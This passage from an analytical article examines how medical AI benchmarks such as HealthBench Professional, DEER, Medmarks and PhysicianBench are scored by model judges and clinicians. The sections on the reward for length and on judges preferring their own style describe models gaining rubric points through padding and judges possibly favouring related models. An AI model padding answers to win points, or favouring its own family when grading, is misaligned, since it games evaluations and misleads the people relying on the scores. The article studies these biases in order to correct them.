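| o1 | 250 hard conversations | 0.08 | 0.18 |
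| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 250 hard conversations | 0.02 | 0.21 |

These models are old, but the pattern is still informative. The standard errors in the smaller reruns are about 0.02, so chance doesn't explain the larger differences. Low scores rose and the highest one fell, which is what a less accurate judge would produce. If a judge randomly misgrades a share *e* of the criteria, a true pass rate of *p* becomes *e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*). With *e* at 10%, a pass rate of 20% becomes 26% and one of 80% becomes 74%, so a weaker judge makes good and bad models look more alike.

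Inspect Evals compared three small judge models with the physicians' verdicts, found no significant difference between them, and kept GPT-4o mini. This comparison was a reasonable way to choose among the three, but it doesn't make their scores interchangeable with GPT-4.1's, so a rubric score should always come with the judge's name and version.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released a second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It has 525 cases in which a clinician talks to the model. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists three uses: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations and the rubrics, and other physicians adjudicated them in several stages. The model judge is now GPT-5.4.

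OpenAI had reason to replace the original HealthBench. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the scores of five recent models on that test range only from 55.8 to 58.3 out of 100, and the company believes the test is approaching a noise ceiling. It also found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on other tests it had held back much better than gains on HealthBench did. For *InclusionMed* (2026), an international collaboration also ran eight models of very different strengths on HealthBench and dropped it because the standard deviation of their scores was no more than 4 points.

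### The reward for length

A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, and padding rarely triggers negative ones. HealthBench's results suggest that this effect can be large. Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for physicians who wrote replies without AI, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o. The physicians probably scored lower because they answered briefly and left out things the rubrics rewarded, not because their advice was worse. When physicians could start from replies by newer models, they scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone (0.49).

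OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. For HealthBench Professional, the formula amounts to:

adjusted score = unadjusted score − 1.47 × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. The system card gives these results:

| Model | Unadjusted score | Mean length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |
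| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 3,618 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 | 3,389 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |

The adjustment doesn't change the order here, but it does on the original HealthBench, where the penalty is 2.99 points per 500 characters. GPT-5.6 Terra leads GPT-6 Astra by 58.7 to 56.9 before the adjustment, but trails it by 57.0 to 58.3 afterwards.

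Old unadjusted scores are therefore hard to compare with new ones. In an earlier chart from OpenAI, GPT-5-thinking scores 67.2 on HealthBench, ten points above GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score. At 2.99 points per 500 characters, length alone would explain the gap if GPT-5-thinking's answers averaged about 3,500 characters. The chart doesn't include their length, and the test setup may also have changed.

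A straight-line penalty is crude because it lowers the score as much for a useful warning as for padding of the same length, and it gives unreasonable results for very short answers. If the formula is applied literally, an empty answer that earned no points and triggered no penalties would gain 4 × 1.47 = 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations with a penalty of 3.92, it would gain 15.7. Still, the adjustment is better than leaving the reward for length in place, and OpenAI publishes both scores with the mean length so that readers can judge its effect.

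OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives adjusted scores of 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1, 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It lists GPT-6 Astra at 63.4, which OpenAI later raised to 64.7 after finding a misconfiguration in its health tests. OpenAI announced a successor to GPT-6 Astra in November, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

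Small gaps in these scores mean little. The standard error of 0.02 in the reruns with 250 conversations implies a standard deviation of about 32 points across conversations. If the cases in HealthBench Professional vary as much, the 95% margin on one model's score is 1.96 × 32/√525, or about 2.7 points either way. GPT-6 Astra's 4.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is probably real, because both models answered the same cases and some of the variation cancels out. The 0.4-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance.

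### Judges that don't know the field

A judge trained on similar text to the model it grades may have learned the same errors. If both have wrongly learned that a drug's normal dose is 1 mg, the judge will mark that answer correct. MORQA's judges did much worse without the doctors' reference answers, which suggests that they lacked the expertise themselves.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests what kind of help a judge needs. The benchmark task consists of writing long research reports on 50 topics in 13 fields. The judge scores every report on the same 101 rubric items, each from 1 to 10. For each topic, an expert also wrote guidance listing specific things that an adequate report should contain, and a second expert from the same field reviewed the guidance.

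Experts rated 45 reports, with two raters for each. Han and colleagues then compared these ratings with the scores of five model judges, adding one kind of help at a time:

| What the judges received | Pearson correlation with experts | Agreement on which of two reports is better | Consistency between judges (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
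| + broad dimensions of quality | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| + the 101 detailed items | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| + expert guidance on the topic | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |
| Two experts compared with each other | 0.81 | 79% | – |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Telling the judges what a good report on the topic contains worked better than having them score a few broad dimensions, while splitting quality into 101 general items brought no improvement. The guidance also narrowed the spread between judges, with the standard deviation of their correlations with the experts falling from 0.16 at the start to 0.06 at the end. It probably helped the weakest judges most.

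With 45 reports, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from about 0.56 to 0.84, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A gain still makes sense. A rubric written for one question, like the one for anaphylaxis, combines the criteria and the guidance.

Guidance can also be wrong. The DEER topics come from Humanity's Last Exam, where many items later needed revision. The experts who adapted the questions checked the original answers and explanations, but any mistake they missed would lead every judge to penalise correct reports. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, observe that some newer judges have enough knowledge to correct a poor reference answer. This keeps good answers from being marked wrong, but the judge is then no longer applying the experts' standard, and a reader can't tell when this has happened.

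### Judges that prefer their own style

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own, but the evidence from judged benchmarks is mixed. In DEER, GPT-5.2 graded reports on five qualities, and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning scored highest on four of them. But GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning came last of four quick models on four of the five, which would be unexpected if the judge simply favoured its own style.

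Medmarks offers a larger comparison. It is an open collection of 30 medical benchmarks, and Warner and colleagues tested 61 models on the part that a program can score, which consists mostly of multiple-choice questions and calculations. They ran 12 configurations on the open-ended part, where nearly every set has two judges. GPT-5 mini is one of them, and the other is Grok 4.1 Fast for numerical ratings or Gemini 3 Flash for other verdicts. Each model's overall result is a weighted average of how often it beats the others. Eight models appear in both published rankings:

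| Model | Rank on automatically scored tasks | Rank on judged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 7 | 5 |
| Baichuan M3 | 8 | 3 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 11 | 4 |

These models are no longer the leaders. Across these eight, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.14, so a model's rank in the first column does not predict its rank in the second. OpenAI made three of the top four models on the judged tasks, and an OpenAI model is a judge on almost all of them. This may be favouritism, though Gemini 3 Pro came only eighth despite a Gemini model helping to grade many of the same tasks. Longer answers from some models, or real differences in ability, could also explain the pattern.

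Using two judges from different companies is a sensible precaution, but averaging their scores hides whether a model does better with a judge from its own family. Reporting each judge's ranking separately would let readers check this. Averaging also doesn't remove a preference that both judges share, such as one for headings and confident prose.

### Errors that no criterion covers

A judge that marks only the listed criteria will overlook anything the experts didn't foresee. Answer C loses 5 points for delaying adrenaline and omitting the second dose, but no criterion penalises the delay as dangerous. In a worse case, Answer A could end by recommending that the second dose go into a vein and still meet all four positive criteria and score 1.0.

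The usual remedy is a general criterion with a large penalty, such as "contains other advice that could harm the patient". HealthBench's deduction for invented clinical information is one example. But a general criterion depends on the judge's own medical knowledge, so it is least reliable for errors that the judge and the model share. Checking every claim against a source gives the judge better evidence than its own knowledge.

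Before the benchmark is final, experts can also improve the rubric by reading a sample of answers from several models and adding criteria for every fault that lost no points. The final comparison should also include other models, because the new criteria will cover the sampled models' mistakes more fully than those of other models.

### Developers that grade their own models

OpenAI wrote HealthBench Professional, trained its judge, ran its competitors' models and published a ranking that its own model leads. OpenAI is open about this, and the cases are public, so others can repeat the test. The InclusionMed collaboration repeated it with the same judge, running each case eight times. Among the ten models highest on the collaboration's overall index, GPT-6 Astra scored highest in all six named medical specialties.

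That rerun confirms OpenAI's arithmetic. It can't reveal a bias in the rubrics or in the judge, because it used both. InclusionMed's other results give some reason to look for one:

| | HealthBench Professional, internal medicine | PhysicianBench, cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.8 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.6 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.8 | 62% |
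| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.6 | 59% |

PhysicianBench gives a model 100 tasks in a simulated patient record system, such as finding results, acting on them and documenting the work. Programs check many of the outcomes, and rubrics cover the reasoning and documentation. A model passes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. With 100 tasks, the 16-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra is probably not due to chance alone.

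The two benchmarks require different skills, so the reversal doesn't prove that the judge is biased. OpenAI's models may give better advice but be worse at carrying it out. However, GPT-6 Astra also leads on InclusionMed's reasoning score, which combines HealthBench Professional with diagnostic cases that another OpenAI model graded. Regrading the stored answers with judges from two other companies would help settle the question and cost far less than running the models again.

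### Blind review by clinicians

Experts can instead judge answers without knowing which system wrote them. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, twelve clinicians preferred answers from general models to those from specialised clinical tools. The general models had also done better on public medical benchmarks. This agreement gives the result some support because the two methods have different weaknesses. A clinician can notice a danger that no rubric lists, and won't favour answers from related models as a model judge might.

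Clinicians, like anyone else, may prefer a longer or more confident answer, so their preference doesn't show that the answer is correct. They can also miss errors outside their specialty.

Panels are also small. Suppose each of twelve clinicians favours one side overall, and the two sides are equally good. Nine or more clinicians would still favour the same side about 15% of the time, and ten or more about 4% of the time. A panel of this size can therefore detect a strong common preference but not a slight one. Having each clinician rate many questions makes the estimate for these twelve people more precise, but it gives little evidence about whether another twelve would agree.

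A panel's verdict also doesn't carry over to new versions, so the clinicians have to start again whenever a company updates its tool. A model judge can grade the new answers the same day.

### Cost, repeatability and errors caught

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Almost nothing per answer once the key exists | Exact | A wrong final choice, but not a bad explanation |
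| Model judge without expert criteria | Low | Varies with the judge and the prompt | Obvious faults and those the judge knows about |
| Model judge with an expert rubric | Many expert hours to write, then low per answer | Good with a fixed judge, poor across judges | Foreseen errors, including omissions |
| Blind expert review | High for every new set of answers | Depends on the panel and can't be rerun exactly | Unforeseen errors too, if they fall within the experts' field |

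DEER's automatic grading, which includes checking claims against sources, costs about $0.50 to $1 per report, or at most $50 for all 50 reports from one system. Writing the rubrics takes the most work. ProfBench's specialists needed 10 to 20 hours per task, so 50 such tasks would take 500 to 1,000 hours, but the builder can reuse the finished rubrics for every later model. Blind review must be repeated for each system, which takes about 17 hours if two clinicians each spend five minutes on each of 100 answers.

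Repeatability also depends on how much a model's own answers vary. When OpenAI asked a model the same HealthBench question 16 times, the worst score could be a third below the average, according to TechRound. A model judge can grade all 16 answers at little extra cost, but few expert panels would agree to grade that many.

Clinicians' time is therefore best spent where the judge is least reliable. They could read the answers that scored highest on the rubric, rather than a random sample, and look for anything dangerous. Each dangerous answer they find points to a missing criterion or a mistake by the judge, which the builder can correct before grading the next model.
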